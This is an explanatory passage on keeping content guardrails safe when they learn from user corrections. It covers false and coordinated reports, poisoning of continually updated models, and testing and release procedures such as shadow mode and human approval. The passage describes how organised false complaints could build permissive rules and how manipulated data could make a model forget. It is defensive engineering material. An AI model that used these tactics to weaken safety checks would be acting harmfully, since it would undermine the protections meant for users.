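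### False and hostile corrections

Users sometimes report a correct verdict as a mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this by reversing some of the reported labels at random. With 20% reversed, LiSA's F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.917, while that of a memory containing only broad rules fell from 0.936 to 0.857. LiSA's confidence check accounted for most of this advantage, since its F1 was 0.854 without the check.

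Organised false reports don't cancel out the way random mistakes partly do. Five pupils who all report that the guardrail wrongly blocked a question about home brewing could give a false rule the support it needs, because the check counts reports, not people. Local rules skip the check. One false report and one genuine report of the opposite kind are enough to create them, although the guardrail receives the amount of evidence for each rule.

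Honest reports are also one-sided, because a pupil whose chemistry question was blocked has a reason to complain and a pupil who got brewing instructions does not. A guardrail that learns from them will probably become more permissive over time. This couldn't happen in the simulation, because the guardrail received a correction for every mistake in either direction.

Methods that retrain on user data face a different danger, which is that an attacker may manipulate the data. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) showed that such manipulation can stop a continually updated network from learning new material and make it forget old material at the same time, though they didn't test guardrails. The manipulation is hard to notice during the current update because it can target data the model hasn't yet encountered.

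At Uber, reports and errors can start an investigation but never change the active policy by themselves. Pal and colleagues remove duplicate examples, record each example's source and limit how many come from any one source. A program may propose new wording for a draft policy, but it can't change labels or approve its own proposal.

### Testing an update before release

The school needs to test verdicts that must stay the same, such as those on threats, wine with chicken and bread dough, and verdicts that must change. Each case that must change also needs a similar one that must not. For example, the verdict on the chemistry question must change, but the verdict on the home-brewing question must not. The school needs both kinds of case because a guardrail that ignored the edit would pass every case in the first group, and one that allowed every alcohol question would pass every case that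 must change.

A clean result is weaker evidence when there are fewer fixed cases. If an update breaks 1% of old verdicts, a random set of 299 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one broken verdict. A set of 50 would include none about 60% of the time. As with a reworded policy, the school should run the old version twice to measure how much its verdicts vary between runs.

A test of an updated guardrail should report results separately for each rule. In a test on public comments, *DriftGuard* found that a measure of change over the whole stream raised no alarm, while the same kind of measure for identity-based harm did. Similarly, a fault in one rule, such as a rule about alcohol, could be hidden by an overall accuracy figure.

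Test cases also need the correct label for the rules in force. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ties every label to a specific version of the policy that nobody can alter afterwards. Specialists label a trusted reference set, and software picks new items that least resemble those already in it, so that the set covers unusual content. In this framework, reviewers who agree with each other but not with the specialists have probably misread the policy, whereas disagreement among reviewers probably means the policy is unclear.

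Pal and colleagues describe the release procedure at Uber in detail:

1. An editor copies the active policy and changes only the copy. The active version stays as it is.
2. The new version must pass fixed limits on missed harm, wrongly blocked messages, reliability and speed. It must do so on three sets of cases: clear behaviours that must never break, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. Examples that prompted the edit can't be used to approve it.
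3. A person reviews and approves the change.
4. In shadow mode, the new version judges a sample of live traffic without affecting users, and the software records where it disagrees with the active version.
5. The new version takes over part of the traffic, then all of it. If something goes wrong, the operator restores the old version.

The policy is a configuration file, so changing it doesn't require new software on the servers. Each agent has its own version of the policy, but all agents share a central list of known attacks. A new entry in that list protects every agent at once, but a badly written one could block harmless messages for all of them.

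A disagreement in shadow mode isn't necessarily an error, since the update is supposed to change some verdicts. A stronger model therefore judges the sampled messages without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then settle the cases where the stronger model and the guardrail disagree, and check some where they agree, in case both are wrong. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how many bad updates the procedure stopped.

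Shadow mode also tests rules about rare subjects poorly. If one message in a thousand is about alcohol, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten such messages, and perhaps none about home brewing. The school would learn more from 50 well-chosen pairs of questions written by its chemistry teachers than from a week of ordinary traffic.
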